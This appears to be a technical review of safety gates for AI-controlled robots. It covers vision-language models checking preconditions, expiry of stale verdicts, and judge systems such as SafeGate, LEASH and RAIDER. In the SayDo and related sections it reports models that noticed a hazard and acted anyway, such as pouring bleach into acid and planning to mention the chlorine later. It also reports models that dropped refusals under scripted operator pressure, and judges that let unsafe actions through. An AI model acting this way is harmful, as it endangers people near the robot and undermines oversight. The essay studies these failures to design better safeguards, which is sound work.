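### Looking again from a better angle

A measurement can be inconclusive because the camera is in the wrong place. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) describes VAP-TAMP, a system that moves the camera when this happens. It turns each precondition into five yes-or-no questions with the same meaning, such as whether the cup is on the table and whether it is resting on the table's surface. A vision-language model answers all five from the same image, and the system uses the majority answer. If the answers largely agree, the system asks the model whether the view is good enough. If the answers conflict or the view is poor, the robot moves in a direction the model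 suggests and repeats the process.

In 100 trials of household tasks with a real robot, VAP-TAMP completed 88%, compared with 76% for OK-Robot and 69% for COWP, two earlier systems. The systems differ in more than their use of the camera, so active perception may not explain all of the improvement. Task success is also a poor measure of false accepts, because a household robot can often notice a mistake and try again.

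A separate simulation with a fixed viewpoint tested when the robot should check. The robot completed 66.5% of tasks when it checked both before and after each action, 53.0% when it checked only afterwards, and 41.5% when it checked only beforehand. Checking afterwards helped more because many simulated failures were failed grasps and cuts, which become visible only once the robot has tried. A gate can also determine slot_empty before the next load by checking that the last tube came out.

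Five answers about the same image share its errors, so a new viewpoint adds more information than another question. But VAP-TAMP limits the number of views and, at the limit, returns the latest majority vote. Three "yes" answers out of five from a poor angle would then count as "true". A safety gate that reaches the limit should instead return "undecided" and block the action.

### How long a reading stays valid

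A correct reading can become wrong before the arm moves. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studied this in five simulated computer systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. The researchers took approvals that were correct when issued and rechecked them eight simulation steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% had become wrong, depending on the system.

Their remedy gives each approval an expiry time, calculated as

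validity = margin / recent change per step

up to a fixed maximum. The margin is the distance between the measured value and its threshold, and the change per step is a moving average. Suppose lid_open requires an angle above 80 degrees, the lid is at 92, and it has recently moved by an average of 0.5 degrees between readings. The margin of 12 degrees then lasts for 24 readings, or 2.4 seconds at ten readings a second. The time runs from the moment the sensor took the reading, so if a vision model needs 20 seconds to interpret an image, its verdict has expired before it arrives.

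With this rule, the share of approvals that went wrong fell to between 0% and 1.8%. In the one system where Shraga and colleagues measured performance, the rule did not reduce it, while a fixed time limit for all approvals did. An exact checker issued the approvals in this experiment, so the results leave out errors in the original judgement.

The rule is an estimate and can fail when something changes suddenly. If the lid's support breaks, the lid's earlier slow movement doesn't predict how fast it will fall. A known maximum speed gives a guarantee. If the lid can't close faster than 60 degrees a second, a 12-degree margin is safe for 0.2 seconds. Slots and hands have no such margin, because a slot goes from empty to full the moment someone inserts a tube.

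### Changes between the check and the movement

Even a very recent check can miss a change if it runs on a copy of the data. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI planner that decides to restart a conveyor. While the command is on its way, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The gate checks its own copy of the line's state, which doesn't show the pause yet, and lets the command through.

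They tested this with a simulated controller and pauses timed to arrive shortly after each command. When the gate checked only its copy, 567 of 1,100 commands took effect on a paused line. When the controller checked its own state in the same 10-millisecond cycle in which it executed the command, none did. The figure of 567 depends on how the pauses were timed, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens in factories. But it shows that AKR's assumption that nothing changes between the last reading and the action can fail within milliseconds.

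Changes that someone has already undone are harder to detect. Suppose a technician reaches into the centrifuge, turns the rotor by hand and steps back. All four preconditions are true again, but slot 3 has moved. D'Agati and colleagues handle this with a version number that increases with every change. The command carries the number from the original check, and the controller refuses the command if the number has since changed. In trials where an operator paused and then resumed the line, a check of current conditions alone let 285 of 1,000 commands through after the interruption, while the version check let none.

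The version number should increase only when relevant data changes. At 100 updates a second, the gate rejected 64% of valid commands when the number increased with every update from any sensor, but none when it increased only if a relevant condition changed between true and false. For the centrifuge, breaking the light curtain could increase the number and reset slot_empty and rotor_stopped to "undecided", because anyone who reaches in could change both.

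| Condition | What can change it | When to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| lid_open | Someone closes the lid, or its support fails | In the control cycle that starts the arm |
| rotor_stopped | The motor starts, or someone turns the rotor | In the control cycle that starts the arm |
| slot_empty | Someone inserts a tube, or the rotor turns | After anyone reaches in or the rotor moves |
| no_hand_in_reach | Anyone nearby | Continuously, until the arm has finished |

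Fresh measurements matter more after long delays. In a job-shop log that D'Agati and colleagues analysed, less than 1% of decisions made at random moments while a machine was idle became outdated within a minute, compared with 14% of those made just as a machine became idle. After an hour, between 5% and 43% were outdated, depending on how the decisions were timed. A load that waits an hour for a technician's approval therefore needs new measurements when the approval arrives.

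A missing or outdated reading is a good reason not to start the arm, but it should never delay a stop. D'Agati and colleagues let stop commands skip the freshness checks and cancel earlier commands still pending for the same machine. Without that cancellation, the conveyor restarted after a stop in 238 of 330 trials, because a restart command was already on its way.

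## How accurately do vision-language models judge preconditions?

A vision-language model can evaluate almost any predicate without a special sensor or extra training. A template turns slot_empty(3) into the question "Is slot 3 empty?", the software sends it to the model with a camera image, and the gate stores the answer as the truth value. Adding a precondition only requires writing a new question. But this convenience usually makes the answers less reliable. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, from human observers to a model's own uncertainty, and found that as verdicts take fewer resources to produce and come earlier and more often, they become weaker evidence about the task.

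The question "Is the lid open?" also leaves out the 80 degrees in the predicate's definition, so the model applies whatever boundary it learned from its training data. If the software accepts only "yes" or "no", the model has to pick one even when the slot is out of view.

### Blocks and households

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on 150 simulated tasks. Half involve rearranging coloured blocks in columns, and half involve a robot doing household chores such as setting a table. The model first answers a yes-or-no question about every predicate in the starting scene, and a conventional planner uses the answers to make a plan. The model then checks the preconditions before each action and the effects after it. If an answer differs from what the plan requires, the model re-evaluates the whole scene and the planner makes a new plan. For comparison, the same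 models also chose actions without a separate planner.

Merler and colleagues screened 21 open models and ran the full test on the best five. The question-and-answer method solved 46% of the block tasks, compared with 9% when the models chose the actions. It solved 5% of the household tasks, compared with 34% when the models chose the actions.

In the block pictures, everything is in view and most relations are clear-cut. In the household scenes, even the strongest models judged nextto, open and reachable correctly less than 90% of the time. They did better on holding and inside, which leave less room for interpretation. The system also made the household task easier by asking the models only about predicates visible from the robot's position and taking others from the simulator.

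Small error rates also add up, because one episode can require up to 120 answers and a single wrong one can ruin the plan. If each answer is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of 120 right answers in a row is 30%. At 98%, it is 9%. Getting through 90% of such episodes without an error would take an accuracy of 99.91%. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with 25 tasks in each row, show how far apart the two measures can be:

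| Tasks | Answers correct | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, simple | 99% | 96% |
| Blocks, medium | 99% | 76% |
| Blocks, hard | 98% | 36% |
| Household, simple | 65% | 16% |
| Household, medium | 76% | 0% |
| Household, hard | 82% | 0% |

In the household tasks, accuracy rises as the tasks get harder, but the success rate falls to zero. Harder tasks probably add many questions whose answer is obviously "no", which raise the average accuracy without helping the robot. One open model, DeepSeek-VL2, tends to answer "no" regardless of the image. It got 88% to 91% of the block questions right, presumably because most statements like "the red block is on the blue block" are false, but it solved none of the tasks.

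Other models, including the AyaVision family, lean towards "yes". Whether such a bias is dangerous depends on how the engineer words the question. A model that leans towards "yes" causes false accepts when the question is "Is slot 3 empty?" and false blocks when it is "Is there a tube in slot 3?". The gate could send the model both questions and allow the load only if the answers are "yes" and "no" respectively. This would expose a simple bias, but it wouldn't help with a black tube that the model fails to detect.

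### Wrong "yes" and wrong "no"

In ViPlan, a wrong "no" often leads to a dead end. In one episode, the model answered that an orange block was not on top of its column when it was. The planner then ruled out a move it needed, found no other plan, and stopped. A wrong "yes" leads the robot to attempt impossible actions. In one case, the model judged that a window was closed when it was already open, so the robot tried to open it. Errors of this kind can repeat indefinitely. Telling the model that its earlier answers had probably caused a failure barely changed the success rates.

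ViPlan counts both errors equally as failures, because its simulator rejects any action whose preconditions are false and leaves the scene unchanged. A laboratory has no such check, so after a wrong "yes" about the lid, the arm would drive the tube into it. ViPlan's success rates therefore don't indicate how dangerous a model's mistakes would be.

### Models from late 2026

ViPlan includes no Claude or Gemini models, and its newest model is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. It therefore lacks 2026 models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Several tests from late 2026 cover some of these, but with different questions.

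*FlowBench* (2026) tests models on the positions of objects in a scene after a movement. On relational questions, such as which object is closer, GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.1, at a low effort setting, scored 89.5%. On threshold questions, such as whether one object is near another, Astra scored 85.6% and Fable 80.6%. People scored 87.2% on relational questions and 71.3% on threshold questions, but they answered a different subset, so the comparison is rough. Preconditions are mostly threshold questions, because the gate has to check whether a lid is open enough rather than compare it with another lid.

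If an evaluator for slot_empty had GPT-6 Astra's 14.4% error rate on threshold questions, whether the slot was empty or full, a "yes" would leave a 1 in 114 chance that the slot was full, given the earlier prior of 19 to 1. That is just within the 1 in 100 limit suggested earlier for harmless samples. To meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, the gate would need four "yes" answers with independent errors.

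Independent errors are hard to get from similar models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), before GPT-6 Astra was added, 16% of the 2,876 questions were answered wrongly by all eight models in all three runs, so a vote among those models could not have produced the right answers. GPT-6 Astra then came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max in colour perception. A laboratory that identifies tubes by cap colour should therefore test that ability separately, since the model with the best overall score may not be the best choice.

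*TuringSpace* (2026) gives models visual puzzles to solve by clicking and dragging on a screen. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts, and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. The clicks and drags landed on their intended targets, but misread screenshots caused 57% of the failures across the models tested. Depth was the leading problem for every model. Even when the models could see the results of their actions, misreading caused 85 of 129 failures. Such misreading is a concern for gates that use a model to check whether the last action worked, for example whether the tube came out of its slot.

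### Planning with imperfect verdicts

A system can tolerate some wrong verdicts if it learns from many verdicts at once. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 both to invent predicates and to judge from images whether they hold. When the existing predicates don't distinguish a successful attempt at an action from a failed one, the system shows GPT-5 both cases and prompts it for a predicate that does. The system keeps the new predicate only if it helps explain the recorded attempts as a whole, so a few misjudged images do little harm.

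Planning is more sensitive to errors, because one wrong predicate in the starting scene can produce a useless plan. On a real arm with five objects, SkillWrapper solved 76.7% of problems in the settings where it had learned. The rate was 66.7% with action descriptions written by a human expert, so better descriptions alone would not have fixed the failures. Misread images are a likely cause, since planning with the expert's descriptions also relied on GPT-5 to interpret the scene.

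Some of the problems were impossible, and the correct response was to find no plan. SkillWrapper recognised all of these in a simulated kitchen but only 66.7% on the real arm. For the rest, it accepted an action sequence that could not reach the goal, which is close to a false accept. The real-arm figure is rough because that test used only five impossible problems and three runs. Yang and colleagues also prove that the learned model approaches the correct one as the robot collects more data, but the proof assumes that GPT-5's verdicts are right. A gate also can't average over many attempts, because it has to decide about one slot from the readings available at that moment.

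### Recognising unsafe situations

The condition no_hand_in_reach requires the model to notice danger, which is rare in most recordings. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*. They used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision), which are much smaller than the leading models but can run on board a robot. The models had to classify 34,912 moments in recordings of mobile robots as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The correct labels came from sensor measurements, mainly distances. For one of the robots, an obstacle within 0.35 metres counted as unsafe.

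Farooq and colleagues tried 96 combinations of model, sensor input and number of past images. None recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe moments, or about 15 of 1,419. The highest overall accuracy was 73.4%, little better than the 71.6% from always answering "safe".

The prompt may explain part of this. It described an unsafe state as contact, collision, "extreme proximity" or an unavoidable immediate collision, and gave no distances. The models may also have labelled some unsafe moments "potentially unsafe", which would be enough to stop a cautious robot. But a gate that acted only on "unsafe" would have missed almost all of them.

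A gate could still use such a model if the model's confidence were low whenever it was wrong. Qwen2.5-VL was somewhat more confident when it was correct, with a correlation between confidence and correctness of 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the input. LLaVA-OneVision showed the same pattern more weakly, and InternVL often showed the reverse. With long image histories and no other sensor data, InternVL's correlation reached −0.52, so its most confident answers were more likely to be wrong and a confidence threshold would have made it worse.

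The models ranked in the same order on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with Qwen2.5-VL first and InternVL last. Even Qwen2.5-VL's result offers limited reassurance, because most of its correct answers concern safe scenes. Its confidence could track accuracy fairly well overall and still be high when it misses a person.

### Why models misjudge scenes

Sometimes the image doesn't show whether a precondition holds, for example because the gripper covers the slot or the hand is behind the lid. A model can report this only if the question allows an answer such as "can't tell", which the gate should store as "undecided". But the model can also be wrong about whether the slot is visible.

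Viewpoint causes errors even when nothing blocks the view, because a flat image contains only indirect evidence of depth. From directly above, a tube held just over a slot can look much like a tube inside it. A side camera would show the difference but might not show the inside of the slots.

Vague predicates such as nextto and reachable need a definition before anyone can judge them. It is better to determine reachability by calculating the distance and comparing it with the arm's range. Compound predicates can be hard to judge even when their definition is exact. In ViPlan, some models scored close to chance on whether a block was the topmost in its column, although the strongest models were almost perfect on whether one block was on another. The software could query the model only on the simpler predicate, for every pair of blocks, and work out the topmost block from the answers. For the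 same reason, a gate should use separate questions about the lid, rotor, slot and hands instead of a single question about whether it is safe to load.

Other properties are not visible. A hot tube may look the same as a cold one, and a closed opaque tube looks the same full or empty. A single photograph may also make a spinning rotor look stationary. At 150 revolutions per minute, the rim of a 250-millimetre rotor moves only 1 millimetre during an exposure of 1/2,000 of a second, so the image may be sharp. Video can have the same problem. If the rotor has 12 identical slots and the camera takes 30 images a second, each slot moves exactly one place between images at this speed, and every image looks the same. An index mark on the rotor would reveal the movement.

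Finally, a model can answer without using the image. Merler and colleagues replaced the camera image with a blank one for InternVL3.5 38B, one of their five main models. When the model answered yes-or-no questions for a planner, success fell to zero. But when it chose the household actions itself, it still solved 24% of the tasks, the same as with images, because the text and its general knowledge of households were enough. An evaluator should fail this test, because if it still answers "yes, the lid is open" to a blank image, it didn't get that answer from the image. It also seems wise not to tell the evaluator the planner's next action, since a request to load a tube suggests that the lid is open.

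People have a similar weakness. On FlowBench questions where a movement had changed which object was in front, people scored only 54%, and every wrong answer would have been right before the movement. A technician who looked at the centrifuge a minute ago may make the same mistake by answering from memory.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Merler and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step before answering. Average success fell from 47% to 44% on the block tasks and rose from 4% to 6% on the household tasks, so there was no clear overall effect. Individual models changed much more. On the hardest block tasks, InternVL3.5 38B fell from 60% to 36%, while the small Qwen3-VL 8B rose from 4% to 40%. With 25 tasks per model, these figures are imprecise, but they are a good reason for a laboratory to test the exact model and prompt it plans to use.

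Reasoning can't repair a wrong observation. In the window example, the model wrongly described the panes as aligned with no visible gap, and its conclusion that the window was closed followed from that description. The newer tests also suggest that perception is a bigger problem than logic. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, visual perception caused 53% of the failures and abstract reasoning only 5%. Most of the rest came from failures to infer things that the image only implied.

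### Extra views and other sensors

Giving a vision-language model more images can make its judgments worse. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (Choe, Sangeetha et al., 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, to detect when a simulated household robot had finished a step. In one case, the model received images from the robot's head camera and both wrist cameras while the robot was supposed to pick up a rubbish bin. The bin was visible in the head camera's image, and the model judged the step complete even though the gripper had not closed.

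Choe and colleagues' system asks the model only after a signal from the gripper or arm suggests that the robot has just picked something up or put it down. For the bin, it waited until the right gripper stopped closing before its fingers met, which means something was between them. It then sent the model the image from that wrist's camera. When they replaced this trigger with a check every ten seconds, the share of goals achieved on 12 tasks fell by 47%. Part of the drop comes from asking more often, since each extra question is another chance of a wrong "yes".

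In the study of unsafe situations, adding past images did not consistently improve accuracy. When the models received no other sensor data, increasing the history from 2 to 32 images left Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at 72% to 73% and reduced InternVL's from 66% to 54%. Moving the camera to a better position, as VAP-TAMP does, is more promising.

*PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) describes a system that writes action descriptions from a single demonstration and then checks their preconditions and effects. For each predicate, the model decides whether the image is enough to judge it. If not, the model can call a tool that measures distances between objects or one that looks up the predicate's most recent value. The second tool is necessary when two situations look the same, as in an oil change, where the cap is on the engine both before and after the job.

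With GPT-5.5, the complete system produced correct plans in 93.3% of 60 simulated trials. Without the stage that runs the plan and checks its predicates, the figure was 76.7%. That stage also corrects plans after failed actions, so the tools alone don't account for the improvement. Kamale and Berenson don't report how often the individual verdicts were right, but they acknowledge that a wrong verdict can introduce errors into a correct description.

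This design gives the model too much freedom for a safety gate. The model sets the distance threshold for each predicate, so "close enough" could mean 2 centimetres in one check and 5 in another. It also determines whether to measure at all, and it won't call the tool if it is wrongly confident about an image. The look-up tool can return an outdated value. A laboratory could keep the tools but fix the thresholds in advance and require measurement.

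A vision-language model can miss unsafe moments even when it is given a good distance measurement. In half of their combinations, Farooq and colleagues gave the models the robot's speed and the obstacle distance from its laser scanner, along with the images. With the longest history, this raised the share of potentially unsafe moments that Qwen2.5-VL recognised from 31% to 50%. But even in these combinations, the models recognised at most 1.06% of unsafe moments. For the robot with the 0.35-metre limit, the correct labels came from the same kind of laser measurement, so one line of code comparing the distance with 0.35 metres would have found nearly all of its unsafe moments.

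## What happens when an AI component is itself the gate?

One line of code can compare a distance with a limit. It can't determine whether a bacterial culture belongs in a particular fridge, or whether a phone would survive where the robot is about to put it. For conditions like these, engineers have started to give AI models a larger part in the gate's decision. There are three common arrangements:

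| What the model supplies | What the code does with it | A model error that can release the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Truth values for listed preconditions | Joins them with "and" | "Slot 3 is empty" when it is full |
| Hazards and missing facts | Applies fixed rules to the list | A hazard left off the list |
| A safety score for the whole action | Compares it with a threshold | A high score for a dangerous action |

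The code is deterministic in all three, so the same inputs always give the same decision. This makes the gate easier to inspect, but the inputs can still be wrong or inconsistent. If a model answers "yes" and then "no" to the same question about the same photograph, the rule allows the load once and blocks it once, even though the code worked correctly both times. Setting the model's temperature (which controls the randomness of its output) to zero doesn't fully prevent this. In *RAIDER*, Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà (2025) ran ten test cases ten times each at temperature zero, and two had lower success rates than the others.

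### Who chooses the questions?

RAIDER reverses the first arrangement. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, chooses which preconditions to check, and software tools supply most of the facts. Before an action, the model identifies which objects the request refers to, writes questions such as "Is anything blocking the book?", and calls tools to answer them. It then decides whether the robot can go ahead.

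Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues compared this with a fixed list of coded checks on 260 simulated household requests. They also tried a version that replaced the tools with a vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT. The table gives the share of cases in which each system reached and explained the right verdict.

| Situation | Coded checks | RAIDER | RAIDER with LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target out of reach | 0% | 86% | 46% |
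| Target obstructed | 0% | 75% | 8% |
| Target in the wrong state | 16% | 97% | 48% |
| Problem with the robot, such as a full gripper | 63% | 85% | 63% |
| No problem | 46% | 92% | 39% |

The comparison puts coded checks at a disadvantage, because the list had no check for distance or obstruction and couldn't handle loosely worded requests. One more line, comparing the target's distance with the arm's 1.1-metre reach, would have caught many of the out-of-reach targets. Conditions that nobody thinks to list are harder to cover. When the robot had to put a mug in a coffee machine, RAIDER looked for anything already inside the machine, a check that a general rule for placing objects would probably omit.

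The last column shows how much the results depend on the facts supplied to the system. RAIDER's tools drew on the simulator's own records, so its results mostly measure whether the model chose the right questions. When LLaVA-NeXT supplied the answers instead, the same procedure explained only 8% of the obstructions.

RAIDER also skipped questions, and these missed checks caused 47% of its failures, while wrong reasoning from complete information caused 26%. A checklist written in code runs every item, so a laboratory could run its own before every load and let a model add checks but not remove any.

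### Hazards and unknowns: SafeGate

In the second arrangement, the model writes a report and code makes the decision. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, SafeGate, which screens each command before the robot starts planning.

A language model reads the command, a text description of the scene, a profile of the person the robot serves, and a statement of the robot's abilities. It looks for four kinds of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential) in the task, the surroundings and the user's situation. For each hazard, it records the severity, whether the hazard is preventable, and how certain it is. It also lists missing facts and marks the critical ones. The next stage matches each hazard to a template, written by people, that contains conditions for preventing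 it. The gate then goes through these rules in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. Reject if a severe hazard can't be prevented.
2. Defer if it is unknown whether a severe hazard can be prevented.
3. Defer if a hazard matches no template.
4. Defer if a critical fact is missing.
5. Defer if the model is uncertain about a critical hazard.
6. Otherwise, authorise.

Deferring usually means asking the user a question. Under the third rule, someone has to write a new template first.

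For the centrifuge, the report might list one hazard, the arm hitting a technician's hand, and mark it critical but preventable. If the matching template requires that no hand is in reach, the gate authorises the command, and the system checks that condition as a guard before the arm moves. But something still has to determine whether a hand is there, so the second arrangement depends on the first.

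People wrote the templates and the rules, but the hazards, their severity and the missing facts come from the language model. The sixth rule therefore works like the closed-world assumption. If the model doesn't report the hand, the report is empty and the gate authorises the command. If the model rates an unpreventable hazard as moderate instead of high, the first rule doesn't apply.

Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate with GPT-4o on a benchmark of 230 written commands. They compared it with two models that judged each command from a single prompt, and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check robot tasks against constraints.

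| System | Unsafe commands authorised (of 100) | Safe commands blocked (of 83) | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 | 28% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 40 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 73 | 72% |
| SELP | 26 | 12 | cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 | cannot defer |

Breaking the question into parts made GPT-4o block far fewer safe commands, and it accepted none of the 100 unsafe ones. By the rule of three, that result shows only that the false-accept rate is probably below 3%. The benchmark also described scenes in text, so it doesn't include camera errors.

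The last column shows SafeGate's weak point. It should have asked for more information when commands were ambiguous, but it did so much less often than GPT-4o alone. A gate that fills gaps with plausible assumptions is least reliable in the cases where a measurement is most needed. Obi and colleagues suggest that structured reasoning resolved some of the ambiguous commands, but they agree that deferral needs more work.

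SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous scenarios in a household simulator, but a gate that blocked everything would have done equally well. The tests on a real robot produced only qualitative results.

### A score for the whole action: LEASH

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the third arrangement to supervise robots controlled by general-purpose AI models. The system has three gates. The task gate checks the user's instruction, and the action gate checks each action the planner proposes. The commit gate interrupts longer movements just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something, because the scene may have changed since the movement began.

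Each gate sends the camera images and a written safety policy to a decision model, which returns a score instead of text. By default this is a model called Jev. The gate allows the action if

s > τ

where s is the safety score, from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold. The threshold is 0.5 for the task and action gates and 0.3 for the commit gate. If s were the probability that the action is safe, this would be the wrong way round, since releasing and pouring are the steps most likely to be irreversible and should need the most certainty. But a model's score isn't necessarily a probability, so a laboratory can't convert 0.3 into a level of risk without testing how often actions with that score turn out to be dangerous.

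To test LEASH, Zhu and colleagues built RoboRisk, a set of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. Some tasks give the robot a harmful instruction, such as putting a phone in a bowl of water. In others, the obvious route is dangerous, or a hand or a pet appears partway through. "Harm" includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Each simulated task ran three times, giving 276 runs per configuration, and each physical task ran once.

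| Planner | Simulated runs with harm: without LEASH | With LEASH | Physical runs with harm (of 13): without LEASH | With LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 | 5 |

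Harm fell for every planner, and the share of runs that ended safely and successfully rose. These effects are large, but they don't come from the gates alone. With LEASH, the planner also receives the safety policy, which the comparison planners never saw, and Zhu and colleagues did not test the policy without the gates. Thirteen runs without harm are also compatible with a true harm rate as high as 21%. The four planners that caused no physical harm each succeeded in 11 of the 13 tasks. None of them completed the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a knife.

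### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

The paper's supplement reports that Jev's task gate judged about 81% of instructions correctly in simulation, with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol as the planner. The gate rarely blocked an acceptable instruction but stopped only about 52% of the unsafe ones, so most of its errors were wrong approvals. The strong planners also had the policy, and they refused the harmful instructions that the gate let through. On the physical robot, the gate's accuracy dropped to between 67% and 73%.

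The action and commit gates look much better, with 98% to 100% accuracy. But a rejected action never runs, so nobody can observe whether it would have caused harm, and Zhu and colleagues scored only the approved ones. Accuracy here is therefore the share of approved actions that were safe. It doesn't measure how many safe actions the gates blocked or what share of unsafe proposals they caught. If the planner rarely proposed anything dangerous, a gate that approved everything would also score well.

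On tasks where the obvious plan was dangerous, GPT-6 Astra succeeded safely in 60% of runs with Jev as the judge and 87% with GPT-6 Luna. Neither combination caused harm, so Jev probably blocked some safe plans, though this evidence is indirect.

### The same gate behind a weaker planner

About 0.05% of the actions that Jev's action gate approved were unsafe when GPT-6 Astra was the planner, compared with 1.4% when GPT-6 Luna was. This difference could arise even if the gate judged both planners' actions equally well, because the same gate will approve more unsafe actions from a planner that proposes more of them.

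Other differences add to this. The action and commit gates can't end a task, so a blocked planner proposes something else, and each new unsafe proposal is another chance for a wrong approval. At the task gate, Jev missed about half the unsafe instructions, and a weak planner is less likely to refuse the ones that get through. Some of GPT-6 Luna's harm came from clumsy movement, such as knocking over objects and colliding with people. A judge that approves "move the cup to the coaster" can't stop the arm from swinging too wide on the way.

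### The delay of a general-purpose judge

GPT-6 Luna was a dangerous planner but the most accurate judge at the task gate. It was slow, taking about 20 seconds per review in early tests. A task needed ten or more reviews, which adds at least 200 seconds to runs that otherwise averaged about 245 seconds. The supplement reports about 12 seconds per review instead. Jev takes 1.5 to 2 seconds per review, and adding LEASH with Jev lengthened the average run by only 1.7%.

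Two seconds is still too slow for detecting people. LEASH also has gaps between its reviews, because the commit gate checks only gripper openings and pouring. On the tasks where a hazard appeared partway through, Gemini 4 Argon caused harm in 8 of 45 runs without LEASH and 9 of 45 with it. A light curtain responds fast enough to detect people and monitors continuously.

### The same decision rule on a computer screen

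Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, apply almost the same rule to software that operates a desktop computer. Before each click, keystroke or other action that changes something, a vision-language model looks at the screen and answers whether the action should run now. The verifier uses the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers:

p(no) = P("no") / [P("yes") + P("no")]

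The verifier blocks the action if p(no) is at least a threshold θ. Suh and colleagues propose running the verifier without enforcing its verdicts, then choosing the smallest θ that keeps wrong blocks within a set limit. They limit wrong blocks because users expect a routine task to run without interruption, and they assume that separate safeguards protect the dangerous steps.

They tested two models at the same threshold of 0.78. They ran working programs from unexpected starting screens to create actions the verifier should block.

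| Model | Correct runs with a wrong block | Wrong actions passed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | up to 8.4% | 17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4% to 25.0% | 6 |

The same threshold thus gave very different protection with two models from the same family. Even for the stricter model, the true rate of wrong passes could be anywhere from about 10% to 47%, because the estimate rests on only 24 cases. The verifier also lets the action run if the model's reply contains neither "yes" nor "no".

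A laboratory gate should reverse both choices. It should set the threshold from trials in which the action is dangerous and block the action when the answer is missing.

### Noticing a hazard and acting on it

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tests whether a planner that already recognises hazards still needs a separate judge, using six models on 11 laboratory and household tasks. The instructions sound harmless, but something in the scene makes them dangerous. In one task, the robot has to put everything that needs to stay cold in the fridge, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for reagents.

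When describing in a chat what a robot should do, the models gave unsafe answers 14% of the time. When they controlled a simulated arm, they acted unsafely in 47% of runs. The increase came from the three open models, while the three closed ones (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2) showed no measurable change.

In 73% of the unsafe cases across all settings, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, poured it anyway, and planned to mention the gas in its report.

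Other experiments found a similar gap for openly harmful instructions. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), six models refused 72% of these instructions in text but only 18% when they controlled a physical arm. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) adds a step in which the same model answers a yes-or-no safety question before the robot moves. The model recognised hazards that its control loop had never prompted it to check for, but the test covered only 15 robot trials.

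So a judge can help even when it is the same model as the planner, because it is asked whether the action is safe and its answer can stop the arm. It helps less when the model doesn't notice the hazard. In SayDo, the models didn't mention the hazard in 32% of the unsafe runs in which they controlled the robot step by step.

The gate's verdict also has to hold when an operator insists. When a model in SayDo refused, a scripted operator pressed it to continue without giving any new information about the hazard. In the step-by-step settings, the models reversed 22% of their refusals, usually at the first reassurance. A gate should reverse a refusal only when it gets new evidence. In the LEASH tests, planners that asked for permission always received it, but the permission did not override the gates.

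### Do the planner and the judge make the same mistakes?

Suppose 2% of a laboratory's tubes are black, and the judge mistakes every black tube for an empty slot but is otherwise always right. On randomly chosen full slots, its false-accept rate is 2%. If the planner misreads the same tubes, it proposes loading a full slot only when the tube there is black, and the judge approves every such proposal. The judge's false-accept rate on the planner's mistakes is therefore 100%, and this is the rate that matters.

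Using a different type of model may not prevent this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev with language models on grading tasks, and the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. A second decision model, from another company, showed a similar pattern. These tests didn't involve robots, but they give little reason to expect independent errors. The paper also cites a warning that Jev may read negation too literally, which is a concern for a condition such as "no hand in reach".

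The evidence is mixed on whether models from different providers share fewer errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, share more errors. Hossain and colleagues found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

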